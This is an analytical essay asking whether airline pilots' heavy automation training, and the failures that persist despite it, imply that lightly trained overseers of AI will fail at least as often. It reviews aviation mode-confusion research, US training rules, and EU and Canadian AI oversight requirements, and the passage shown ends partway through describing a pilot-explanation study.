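# What airline pilots' automation training implies for training the people who oversee AI

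## The argument and the terms it uses

Airline pilots must earn a type rating, a qualification to fly one aircraft type, and then keep passing recurrent training, the periodic simulator sessions and checks required to stay in the job. Overseers of AI systems, the people who watch what a system does or produces and correct, override or stop it, face much lighter demands. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which rewrote the AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act, requires companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any individual's level of it. Yet trained pilots still misread their automation, occasionally with fatal results, and some people infer that lightly trained overseers of AI will do no better.

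The inference rests on four premises.

- Premise 1: Airline pilots receive more and better training for supervising automation than any rule requires AI overseers to have.
- Premise 2: Trained pilots still misunderstand their automation or fail to notice what it is doing.
- Premise 3: The omission of the right training does not by itself explain those failures.
- Premise 4: Overseeing AI is no easier to train people for than supervising an airliner's automation.
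- Conclusion: Lighter training will leave failures at least as common among AI overseers as they are among pilots.

Reading the rules mostly settles Premise 1. Simulator studies and accidents such as Asiana 214 and Air France 447 provide evidence about Premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 are harder to test, because Premise 3 concerns training that pilots did not get and Premise 4 compares two different jobs.

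### An ordinary descent

Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews, treats three systems as a set: the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, including the elevators, hinged panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down for climbing and descending. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers. The flight management system holds the planned route with its altitudes and speeds, calculates a path through them and supplies targets to the other two. Pilots give instructions through a keyboard, which suits the overall plan, or through a panel of knobs and buttons, which suits immediate changes. The mode display, a row of abbreviations on each pilot's main screen, shows which mode each system is in.

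Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet. The pilots have entered the arrival route, and the computer has worked out the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should start down to meet the altitude and speed limits along the way. The pilots select vertical navigation, the mode in which the autopilot and autothrottle follow the computer's path. At the top of descent, the thrust drops, the nose goes down, and the aircraft follows the path with nobody touching the controls. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA, class this mode as the highest level of automatic control and recommend it for stretches of flight where the plan is unlikely to change.

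Then an air traffic controller asks for an immediate descent to 12,000 feet. Retyping the plan would take too long, so a pilot dials 12,000 into the panel and presses the button for a simpler mode, which on a Boeing 737 is level change. The autothrottle now holds the engines at idle, and the autopilot controls speed by lowering the nose to go faster and raising it to slow down. Neither system holds a set rate of descent, so the rate depends on idle thrust and the chosen speed. Nearer the airport, the aircraft picks up the glideslope, a radio beam marking the path to the runway. The autopilot now needs the elevators to keep the aircraft on the beam, so the autothrottle controls speed with thrust. Airbus's general rule is that the elevators hold speed on a segment flown at constant or idle thrust, and the throttles hold speed on a segment with a set path.

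Different devices therefore control speed at different points in the same descent, and some of the handovers happen without a command. On reaching 12,000 feet, the autopilot levels off and changes mode by itself. Another mode, vertical speed, holds a chosen rate of descent. If a 737 pilot selects a rate so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the automation reverts to level change. In both cases a few letters change on the mode display, and a pilot who misses them may go on assuming that the autothrottle is controlling the speed. This happened on Asiana 214. According to the American investigators' summary, the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, none of the three pilots watching noticed the autothrottle enter a mode that does not control airspeed.

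An advisory committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts much of the blame on manufacturers. In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, the committee objects to the large number of modes and the complex relationships among them, but it still asks for thorough training because redesign is slow and existing fleets will keep flying. It also holds that calling out a mode change matters less than understanding its consequences and anticipating the next one, which is a demanding standard for pilots.

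### Mode confusion, automation surprise and automation bias

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it uses. Inputs that look alike can therefore mean different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle through a single display, so that 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path descends at only about 620 feet per minute, a quarter of the 2,500.

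Mode confusion is mistaking which mode the automation is in, or expecting it to behave as one mode would when it will behave differently. (*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) repeats a narrower definition, which covers only crews who are wrong about the active mode.) One example is the airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Dialling in a lower altitude on that aircraft would ordinarily just store a new target. But if the autopilot was already levelling off and the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously set altitude, the same action engaged a mode called open descent, in which the engines idled, the elevators controlled speed and programmed altitude limits did not apply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was so close to its target, expected no mode change, and so may not have watched for one. The crew discovered what had happened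 ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

An automation surprise is an event in which working automation does something its operator did not expect, or does nothing when the operator expected it to act. In one pilot report collected by Sarter and Woods, a 737 reached the point where it should have started descending, with the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation engaged, but it stayed level. Controllers had earlier held the flight at 29,000 feet when the plan called for 31,000, and nobody had updated the cruise altitude in the computer. While the pilots worked out what was wrong, their speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

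These pilots knew which mode was active but were wrong about what it would do with an out-of-date number, which the broad definition above also counts as mode confusion. The two terms overlap a good deal in practice. The confusion is the mistaken belief, and the surprise is the moment the aircraft's behaviour exposes it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews mostly discover the mistake from what the aircraft does rather than from the displays, which can leave too little time to recover. A crew may also stay confused for a whole flight without finding out, if nothing on that flight depends on the belief.

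Automation bias means relying on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. It can occur without a wrong belief about the mode or an unexpected event. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, lists a version of it as a common error. The flight director, a companion to the autopilot, displays bars on the artificial horizon that show the pitch and bank needed to stay on the programmed course. A pilot flying by hand keeps the aircraft symbol aligned with the bars. If the programmed course is wrong, the pilot can follow the bars perfectly and still fly off the route, even though other navigation instruments in view show the error.

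Automation bias is also the term that carries over to AI most easily. A person reading a model's recommendation may have no mode display to misread, but must always decide whether to accept the output or check it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term for over-reliance on AI that persists despite contradictory information, and warn that it erodes a user's ability to control the system.

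Training helps with some of these problems more than others. Woods and Sarter find that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions combine: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator has gaps in their mental model of how it works, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Training can fill gaps in the mental model, but it can only partly compensate for weak feedback and cannot make the automation wait for a command. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* also separates inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's state, and rejects the idea of a single remedy for both.

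### Measuring the benefit of training

Let d be an amount of training, and let R(d) be the residual failure rate: the share of situations needing human correction that people with that much training still fail to correct. R(0) is the rate for people with no training in supervising the system. The benefit of training is then

1 − R(d)/R(0),

the fraction of untrained failures that the training removes.

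We cannot determine this benefit just from knowing that R(d) is above zero. Suppose trained people miss 5% of the situations in which they should step in. If untrained people would miss 50%, training has removed nine tenths of the failures. If untrained people would also miss 5%, training has achieved nothing, and if they would miss 4%, it has made matters worse. Someone who studies only trained people cannot distinguish these three cases. Anyone reasoning from airline accidents has this problem, because airlines do not put untrained people in charge of airliners. Premise 2 concerns only R(d), so using it to draw a conclusion about the value of training also requires R(0), or at least R at some smaller amount of training.

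### Three readings of "upper bound"

People persuaded by the argument may sum it up with the slogan that the pilots' record is an upper bound on what training can do for AI overseers. An upper bound on success is a lower bound on R(d). The slogan can mean at least three things.

On the strict-ceiling reading, no amount or kind of training can push the failure rate below some positive floor. This reading does not need Premise 1, because who trains more does not matter if nobody can get below the floor. It does need Premise 2, Premise 4 to extend the floor to AI, and a claim considerably stronger than Premise 3. Premise 3 denies only that an omission in pilots' training fully explains their failures, while a strict ceiling also implies that no untried course could get below the floor. The best support for it comes from research on automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use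 of automation* concludes that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. But training that cannot prevent a bias could still make it much rarer, and even a strict ceiling would worry hardly anyone if the floor were one failure in a thousand.

The comparison reading is the one that matches the conclusion as stated: if more training left failures, less training will leave them too, at no lower a rate. It uses all four premises, and writing it out shows where each one enters. Let P(d) be the residual failure rate for pilots and A(d) the rate for AI overseers, and let h be the heavy training that pilots get and l the light training that overseers get. Then the argument is

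A(l) ≥ P(l) ≥ P(h) > 0.

Premise 4 gives the first step, that overseers fail at least as often as pilots when both have equal training. The middle step combines Premise 1, which makes l smaller than h, with an assumption that cutting training never reduces failures. Premise 2 gives the last step, that pilots' failures are above zero even after heavy training. The argument also needs Premise 3, because the chain treats training as a single quantity. If pilots' courses had left out the part that mattered, h would be large in hours but small in effect, and a short course containing that part might work better.

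Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. "No easier to train people for" could mean only that an hour of training removes no larger a fraction of failures in AI oversight than it does in a cockpit. If AI oversight were the simpler job, and untrained overseers already failed less often than untrained pilots, overseers could still fail less often after the same training. The argument needs the stronger claim that overseers fail at least as often as pilots at the same level of training. Even if every step holds, the argument establishes only an ordering, not the size of the gap. Light training could still remove most of the failures that untrained overseers would commit.

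On the diminishing-returns reading, each further hour of training removes fewer failures than the hour before. This is a claim about the shape of R(d), so establishing it takes measurements at three or more amounts of training, and Premise 2 supplies only one. Premise 3 helps rule out that the curve flattened only because the later hours taught the wrong things. Applying the claim to AI would require extending Premise 4 to cover the shape of the curve. Premise 1 is not needed to establish the shape, but it affects what follows from it. If returns do diminish, the early hours remove the most failures, so overseers who have had few hours stand to gain more from an extra hour than pilots do. Diminishing returns would therefore be closer to a reason for training AI overseers than a reason against it.

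### What the argument takes for granted

The comparison depends on three assumptions not stated in the premises. The middle step of the chain already relied on one, that more training does not increase failures. This is plausible for most skills but not guaranteed for supervision. A course that mainly shows a system working well could raise people's trust in it faster than their ability to catch its errors, and they would then check it less.

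It also assumes that the content of the training fits the job. Hours are a poor measure of training if they are spent on the wrong material. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, and that they taught recipes more than anyone liked. Woods and Sarter also describe commercial pressure to shorten courses, which is strong enough that airlines tend to use improvements in teaching to cut training time rather than to produce better pilots. A large h may therefore include little practice with the unexpected mode changes that cause trouble.

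The remaining assumption is that other safeguards are equal. Airliners carry two pilots, and the FAA committee makes both responsible for being aware of the modes. Air traffic controllers also watch the flight, and in the 737 case they issued an alert after the late descent. These safeguards catch errors whatever the pilots have learned, so a low failure rate in aviation is not due to training alone. An overseer working alone could do worse than a pilot for reasons that no course would fix. But an overseer with little training may fail less often than a pilot 500 feet above the ground if they have an hour to review an AI system's decision before it takes effect and a colleague to ask.

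## How much training pilots receive and how much AI law requires

Premise 1 is easy to confirm for total hours. US rules require a newly hired first officer to complete roughly 147 hours of instruction and supervised flying before flying a jet airliner without a check pilot watching, in addition to the flying experience needed for the licence. EU law sets no required hours for people who oversee AI. However, Premise 1 concerns training for supervising automation, and aviation rules don't specify how many of the 147 hours must cover that.

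### Qualifying on an airliner

A US airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to get an airline transport licence, though military pilots and graduates of approved aviation degrees need fewer. Candidates also take a preparatory course with at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. At least six of the simulator hours are in a full flight simulator, a moving replica of a large aircraft's cockpit. The rest cover automated flight and navigation with a flight management system.

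The airline then trains the pilot on a particular aircraft. eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, requires each airline to keep a written curriculum for every aircraft type and to get the FAA's approval before using it. The FAA first reviews the plan, then evaluates the training as the airline delivers it. It gives final approval only if the airline shows that people who finish the course can do the job.

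eCFR's *§ 121.419 Pilots and flight engineers* requires at least 120 hours of ground school for a pilot new to jets, or 110 for someone who has taken the preparatory course. It requires two more hours on stalls and recovery from extreme attitudes. These totals include the 40 hours of induction for new recruits in eCFR's *§ 121.415 Crewmember and dispatcher training program requirements*. The FAA can approve a shorter course if the airline justifies it.

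eCFR's *§ 121.424 Pilots* sets 20 hours of flight training for captains and 10 for first officers, but an airline can use a simulator course instead if it covers the required manoeuvres and ends in a proficiency check, a test flown in front of an examiner. Where the hours do apply, a pilot who makes good progress, has the instructor's recommendation and passes the flight check can skip the rest. An airline loses this option at any training base where a fifth of the pilots checked this way over six months fail. Under US rules, flight hours are therefore largely a means to passing the check.

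After earning the type rating, the new pilot flies passengers under supervision. According to a 2013 FAA legal interpretation, this supervised flying lasts 25 hours for initial training on jets and counts toward the minimum of 100 hours of airline flying required to consolidate the pilot's skills. The 1995 rule that introduced the 100-hour minimum (govinfo) gives pilots 120 days to complete it.

The 147 hours consist of 112 hours of ground school, 10 of flight training and 25 of supervised flying. This total is only a rough guide to what pilots get, because many large US airlines train under the Advanced Qualification Program, in which the FAA approves courses built around demonstrated proficiency rather than fixed hours.

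### Staying qualified

Pilots of jets must also complete 24 hours of recurrent ground training plus half an hour on extreme situations. The ground training includes a quiz or other review of what they still know about the aircraft. ChanRobles' reprint of the qualification rules, *14 C.F.R. Subpart O—Crewmember Qualifications*, gives the interval for recurrent training as 12 months.

Captains are tested most often. Under LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, a reprint of the rule on proficiency checks, a captain must have passed a check on the aircraft type within the past 12 months. The captain must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. Captains also have a yearly line check, described in CustomsMobile's *§ 121.440*, with an examiner on board for at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's routes. First officers have longer intervals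 between checks and can substitute simulator training more often.

The simulator course gives each pilot at least four hours at the controls, with a briefing before and after. It can consist of set manoeuvres or of line-oriented flight training, in which a complete crew flies two realistic flight segments and deals with abnormal and emergency events on the way. The line-oriented version must give pilots a chance to show they can manage their workload and monitor the flight. It is the part of the recurrent programme that comes closest to practising an overseer's work.

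Every two years pilots also repeat most of their extended envelope training, which takes them to the edges of normal flight and beyond. They fly slowly by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings, recover from extreme pitch or bank angles and, with an instructor guiding them, recover from a full stall. The airline must analyse each pilot's results, identify pilots who perform poorly or fail several checks, and give them remedial training.

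A pilot who does not complete the required check or course cannot serve on a flight, and the airline cannot use that pilot. Under the EU's standard scheme, which is similar, a type rating for an airliner expires after one year unless the pilot passes another check. Airlines also test pilots every six months and observe them on an ordinary flight once a year.

### How much of this concerns automation

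These totals do not establish a legal minimum for automation training. The ground school syllabus lists weather, weight and balance, air traffic control, engines, fuel consumption and many other subjects, but not the autopilot or the flight management system. These two systems come under an item on major aircraft systems, which gives flight controls, electrics and hydraulics as examples and adds "other systems as appropriate". The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, cites this item as the legal basis for training pilots in their airline's automation policies. An airline must therefore teach the subject, but it settles the number of hours with the FAA when it submits the curriculum.

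Simulator time is no easier to divide. Pilots use the automation during much of it, so a session on engine failures may also give them practice with modes. But a pilot can spend four hours in a simulator, mostly with the autopilot on, and never meet an unexpected mode change. The compulsory extended envelope exercises mostly concern flying by hand. A supervisor of automation needs that skill to take over, but practicing it does not teach anyone to notice when taking over is necessary.

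The preparatory course before the licence is about the closest US rules come to reserving time for automation. Up to four of its simulator hours cover automated flight and navigation together, far fewer than 147. Even so, pilots very likely get far more training in supervising automation, because they learn it throughout the course and then practise it under supervision on real flights, though the legal minimums don't show how much more.

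### The inspector general's audit

In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that airlines trained pilots to use and monitor automation while keeping up their manual flying skills. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, drew on visits to nine airlines chosen at random from 81.

The auditors reviewed 19 of those airlines' plans for initial simulator training and found that only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring, the task of watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. An instructor can teach monitoring even if the plan doesn't use the term, so the count may understate what pilots learned. But it suggests that FAA inspectors would have had little basis in the other 14 plans for requiring the airlines to teach monitoring. Inspectors also told the auditors they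 did not know how to assess monitoring other than by listening for callouts, the short announcements pilots make when something changes.

Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in crew resource management, a course on teamwork, leadership and decisions in the cockpit. The auditors did not accept this as a substitute. They cited an industry report that found such courses offer little guidance on managing attention when several tasks compete for it, which is most of the difficulty in monitoring.

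Training in manual flying had similar gaps. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to practise it, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot authorised to conduct tests for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of making an error during the test. The auditors also cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA standard of 4. Pilots can evidently pass the official checks and still fall short on skills that those checks let them avoid using.

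The inspector general recommended that the FAA define metrics for training and evaluating pilot monitoring and develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual flying practice. The FAA accepted the recommendation on manual flying and pointed to new requirements it had already adopted. It agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but refused to base monitoring training on metrics. The auditors considered both replies inadequate and left the recommendations open.

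This finding qualifies the word "better" in Premise 1. Pilots undoubtedly sat more examinations than AI overseers do, but in 2016 those examinations were weak on monitoring, the skill the two jobs most clearly share.

### What has changed since 2016

The new manual flying exercises are now compulsory. *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024), the annual code of federal rules, gives 12 March 2019 as the deadline for extended envelope training, which includes departures and arrivals flown by hand. The rules still set no total for manual flying.

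Guidance on monitoring has also improved. The FAA described pilots' monitoring duties in 2017 and went much further in November 2022 with Advisory Circular 120-123, the *Flightpath Management* document mentioned above. The circular, which the FAA still lists as active, treats manual flying, automation, monitoring and control of the aircraft's speed and height as parts of one job. Both pilots are responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and for being able to fly it there by hand.

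According to its chapter on automation, pilots should learn to read each abbreviation on the mode display, explain its effect on the other systems, anticipate the next normal mode and correct an unexpected one. They should also understand whether the aircraft is controlling speed with pitch or with thrust, as in the descent described earlier. Training should include failures that are hard to diagnose or have no checklist, and faulty sensors that give the automation bad data. The FAA accepts that no course can cover every malfunction, so pilots also need to recognise the effects of a partial failure they haven't seen before.

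The monitoring chapter gives pilots a procedure for stepping in. The monitoring pilot first points out the deviation, then suggests a correction, and takes the controls if the flying pilot does not respond in time. Some airlines set the limit at two unanswered challenges. Pilots also learn to check whether a computed figure is reasonable by comparing it with their own rough estimate. If they have no time to investigate a discrepancy, they can fall back on a simpler, more cautious option.

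According to an appendix, some airlines found that calling out mode changes worked well until crews became busy and stopped doing it. Some airlines therefore reserve callouts for changes that the crew did not expect or that happen at a critical point in the flight. This approach would reduce routine announcements and might help crews pay more attention to the ones that matter.

The circular is advisory, however. Existing rules require airlines to train pilots in its four topics, but airlines can choose another acceptable method. Its chapters on automation and monitoring call for instructors to assess pilots' skills but set no minimum number of hours or scoring scale. The guidance therefore addresses much of the auditors' complaint about content but does not provide the metrics they wanted.

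### What EU law requires of people who oversee AI

The AI literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them in their work. In its original form, Article 4 of the AI Act required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating the systems on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It gave employers that goal but did not define a sufficient level or prescribe a course.

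The European Union's Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) replaced this text on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider users' existing knowledge and training, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people on whom it will be used.

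Legislators made the change mainly because they judged that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small firms in particular. To help employers comply, the European Commission must publish practical examples, and the board of national AI authorities must recommend common objectives. Neither task creates an examination, so an employer that gave staff a sensible online module without testing whether they understood it could plausibly satisfy the new Article 4.

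Stronger rules will apply to people assigned to oversee high-risk AI systems. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Unlike the new Article 4, this requirement concerns the person doing the job. The exemption from guaranteeing anyone's literacy limits only the Article 4 duty, so on a plain reading a deployer could not use it to excuse an incompetent overseer.

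Article 14(4)(b) mainly binds providers, who must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might do this through instructions, warnings or screen design. The provision does not require a training course or evidence that overseers catch more errors.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union has deferred both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 26(2) may therefore never apply to some people who oversee old high-risk systems at private companies.

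Penalties fall on organisations. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaches it can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's main list of fines omits Article 4, so national law largely determines the penalty for breaching it. The new regulation lets the EU's AI Office fine companies under its supervision for breaking any applicable provision. These are chiefly companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and very large online platforms and search engines. They do not include ordinary employers that buy AI tools.

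### A stronger rule in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, has come closer to the aviation approach. The version revised in 2023 matched training to the system's impact, which it rated on four levels. At the lowest level, departments had no training duty. At the second, they had to provide documentation on the system's design and functionality. At the third, staff also had to complete training courses. At the highest, the courses had to recur and the department needed a way to verify that staff had completed them.

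This requirement is more specific than anything in the EU's Article 4, because it calls for repeated training on a particular system. But verifying that people completed training is much weaker than testing their proficiency. A department could meet the requirement with attendance records, while an airline needs an examiner to watch the pilot perform.

### The regimes side by side

The table gives legal minimums. Airlines and employers can both do more.

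| | US airline pilots on jets | EU AI literacy duty, since July 2026 | EU overseers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Canadian federal systems, highest level, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 112 on the ground, 10 to 20 in flight or a simulator course, and 25 supervised; then 24.5 on the ground each year | None set | None set | None set |
| System-specific content | A curriculum for each aircraft type, with no set share for automation | Employer considers the context of use | "Necessary" training, with support for awareness of automation bias | Design and functionality of the system |
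| Practice with failures | Abnormal and emergency events in a simulator | None required | None specified | None specified |
| Examination | Proficiency checks, plus line checks for captains | None | None specified, but overseers must be competent | Proof of completing courses |
| Repetition | Yearly ground training; captains checked or retrained every six months | No interval | No interval | Recurring courses |
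| Consequence of failing | Pilot cannot serve | No automatic bar on the individual; possible penalty for the organisation | No automatic bar on the individual; possible fine for the organisation | No automatic bar on the individual; department answers for non-compliance |

Premise 1 holds most clearly for examination, practice with failures and the consequence of failing. Pilots must show an examiner that they can do the job, and they lose the right to do it if they cannot. None of the AI rules in the table requires anything comparable. The premise also holds for total hours. It holds for repetition and system-specific content too, except perhaps in comparison with the Canadian rule.

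The comparison is less certain for automation itself. Pilots almost certainly get more practice supervising automation than AI rules require of anyone, but the legal minimums do not measure that practice, and in 2016 the auditors found that monitoring was poorly specified and poorly tested. The *Flightpath Management* circular makes good training more likely but does not require its methods. In the notation used earlier, h is certainly larger than l when both count all hours of training. It is unknown how much larger h is when both count only useful practice in catching the automation's mistakes.

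The gap may also narrow after 2027. An employer that takes Article 26(2) seriously could test its overseers on realistic errors, repeat the test each year and reassign anyone who fails. The article does not specify these steps, but the term "necessary competence" is broad enough to include them, and the Commission must issue guidelines on how Article 26 applies.

Some AI overseers also have long professional training of another kind. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan has spent years in medical school and specialist training, with examinations along the way. Little of that training may have concerned AI, so Premise 1 can still be true of the radiologist. But a doctor who can read the scan unaided may spot a wrong answer without knowing how the software works. Such a doctor could have a fairly low failure rate before any training in oversight, so it is harder to infer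 "more failures" from "less training in supervising automation" for doctors than for a new recruit who depends on the system for the answer.

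## How often trained pilots misunderstand their automation

Premise 2 is true, but how bad the problem looks depends on how researchers measure it. Most qualified airline pilots get the harder situations wrong when researchers test them on situations chosen to expose misunderstandings. Pilots asked about ordinary flying report roughly three surprises a year, nearly all harmless. These results are compatible because the tests concentrate on situations that a pilot might not meet for years.

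### Twenty pilots in a 737 simulator

Sarter and Woods tested 20 volunteer pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had flown older aircraft for about 5,000 hours on average and had nearly finished the first simulator stage of their conversion to the 737. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, taking notes and introducing failures.

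The researchers had already surveyed pilots and watched training sessions to find out what caused trouble, and they built the flight around those problems. Some of the tests were events, such as a new clearance or the loss of a radio signal. Others were questions, such as what the mode display would show next or how the pilot would get out of a particular mode. The researchers asked these during quiet stretches without stopping the simulation. Asking in the cockpit tested whether pilots could apply what they knew, which a written exam might not show.

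Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine work of changing the route, setting up a holding pattern, entering altitude limits or preparing for an instrument approach. But more than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven other tasks, including predicting the mode display during takeoff, explaining how the aircraft controls its speed in two types of vertical navigation descent, and abandoning a takeoff at low speed.

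Another of the seven was getting out of approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. A pilot might need to do this quickly if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Once the 737 had captured the beams, a pilot could get out of the mode in three ways: press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two of them, and seven couldn't name any. The other seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't. The most common mistake was to think that pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the mode.

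The observer also cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars then disappeared from the display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Just over half of the pilots could explain the consequences of the failure. Only 15% knew that the same failure below 1,500 feet would have disconnected the autopilots.

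### Stopping at 40 knots

The abandoned takeoff shows how a pilot can know a procedure well and still get it wrong. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would stop the aircraft at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. A takeoff in this aircraft goes as follows:

1. The pilot pushes the throttles part of the way forward and presses the go-around buttons.
2. The autothrottle moves the throttles the rest of the way to takeoff thrust. The mode display shows N1, the name for a measure of engine speed.
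3. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps seeking takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the throttles back and lets go, it pushes them forward again.
4. At 64 knots, the display changes to THR HOLD. The autothrottle stops moving the throttles, so they stay wherever the pilot puts them.

At 40 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull back the throttles. Otherwise the engines may return to takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to brake. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked them directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised their mistake, and two were unsure but said they would hold the throttles back just in case. The other four pilots included the step, though one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what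 would happen without it.

Most pilots gave an answer that would have worked at 70 knots. The usual procedure is wrong only in the first few seconds of the takeoff roll, when pilots rarely have to stop, which may be why training and years of flying had not corrected their misunderstanding.

However, the pilots only described what they would do. In a real aircraft, they might feel the throttles move under their hand and hold them back, as the two unsure pilots argued. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move has no reason to guard against it. Either way, the share of pilots who would lose control of a real abandoned takeoff could be much smaller than the 80% who gave an incomplete procedure.

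### What experience changed

The study included newcomers to the 737, so it gives some idea of how practice affects pilots' mistakes. A common slip was to enter a new target and then forget to engage the mode that would use it. The six newcomers did this nine times in total and the 14 experienced pilots did it twice, about a tenth as often per pilot. Five of the six newcomers also couldn't describe how to program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, while none of the experienced pilots had trouble with this.

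Experience helped less with the automatic reversion from vertical speed mode to level change. None of the six newcomers could say what would happen if a pilot selected too steep a climb, and five of the 14 experienced pilots couldn't either. On the seven tasks that most pilots found hard, Sarter and Woods reported no major difference between the groups. With only six newcomers, they could have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a large one.

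This is probably because airline flying gives pilots practice at only some of these tasks. They enter targets and engage modes on every flight, and they soon find out if they forget. But they may go years without abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots or losing the glideslope. A pilot who has almost stopped making everyday mistakes can therefore still fail often in rare situations.

Pilots may also be unaware of what they don't know. "I never knew that I did not know this", one participant said after the flight. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had led them to expect, particularly among the experienced pilots. They suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar modes and so seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge. If so, surveys that ask pilots how well they understand their automation will understate the problem.

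### Looking at a mode without acting on it

Mode confusion may occur because pilots don't look at the mode display often enough. In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots spent far more time looking at basic flight information than at the automation's settings, and they frequently missed automatic mode changes. Focusing on basic flight information may be reasonable, since flying at the wrong speed is dangerous in any mode, but it means that many mode changes will go unseen until they affect the flight.

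*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes a part of the experiment in which looking at the display was not enough. While the aircraft was cruising, the researchers put it into VNAV ALT, a vertical navigation mode that would keep it level when it reached the top of descent. The pilots needed VNAV PTH, the mode that would start the descent. On the display, the two mode names differ only in their last three letters.

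Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the top of descent. Of the 16 who didn't, nine had looked at VNAV ALT on the mode display and done nothing about it. A reminder to check the display might have helped the other seven, but these nine had already checked it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain the failure.

Eye tracking can't show what went wrong for those nine. They may have looked without taking anything in. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds wander, that a pilot facing a display may be concentrating on a radio message, and that people often overlook things they don't expect. A pilot can look at the flap setting before takeoff and fail to see that it is wrong, as happened on Spanair flight 5022. Or the nine may have read the label correctly but not known that VNAV ALT would prevent the descent. A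 lesson on what each mode does would help only with this second problem.

Eye tracking can also understate pilots' awareness, because pilots notice some changes, such as a rapidly moving altitude scale, in their peripheral vision. Mumaw and Billman therefore consider taking the right action at the right time the best evidence of awareness, though they would still ask pilots what they understood. Judged by their actions, 16 of the 20 pilots failed this test.

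### Explaining the automation's behaviour

In both simulator studies, pilots had to understand the automation while flying. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe instead gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which the automation did something unexpected, and asked for as many explanations as each pilot could think of. They got 178 usable responses. All of these pilots explained the takeoff event in the table below. Half also explained two of the other events, and the other half explained the remaining two. The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if it didn't explain how the cause produced the behaviour.

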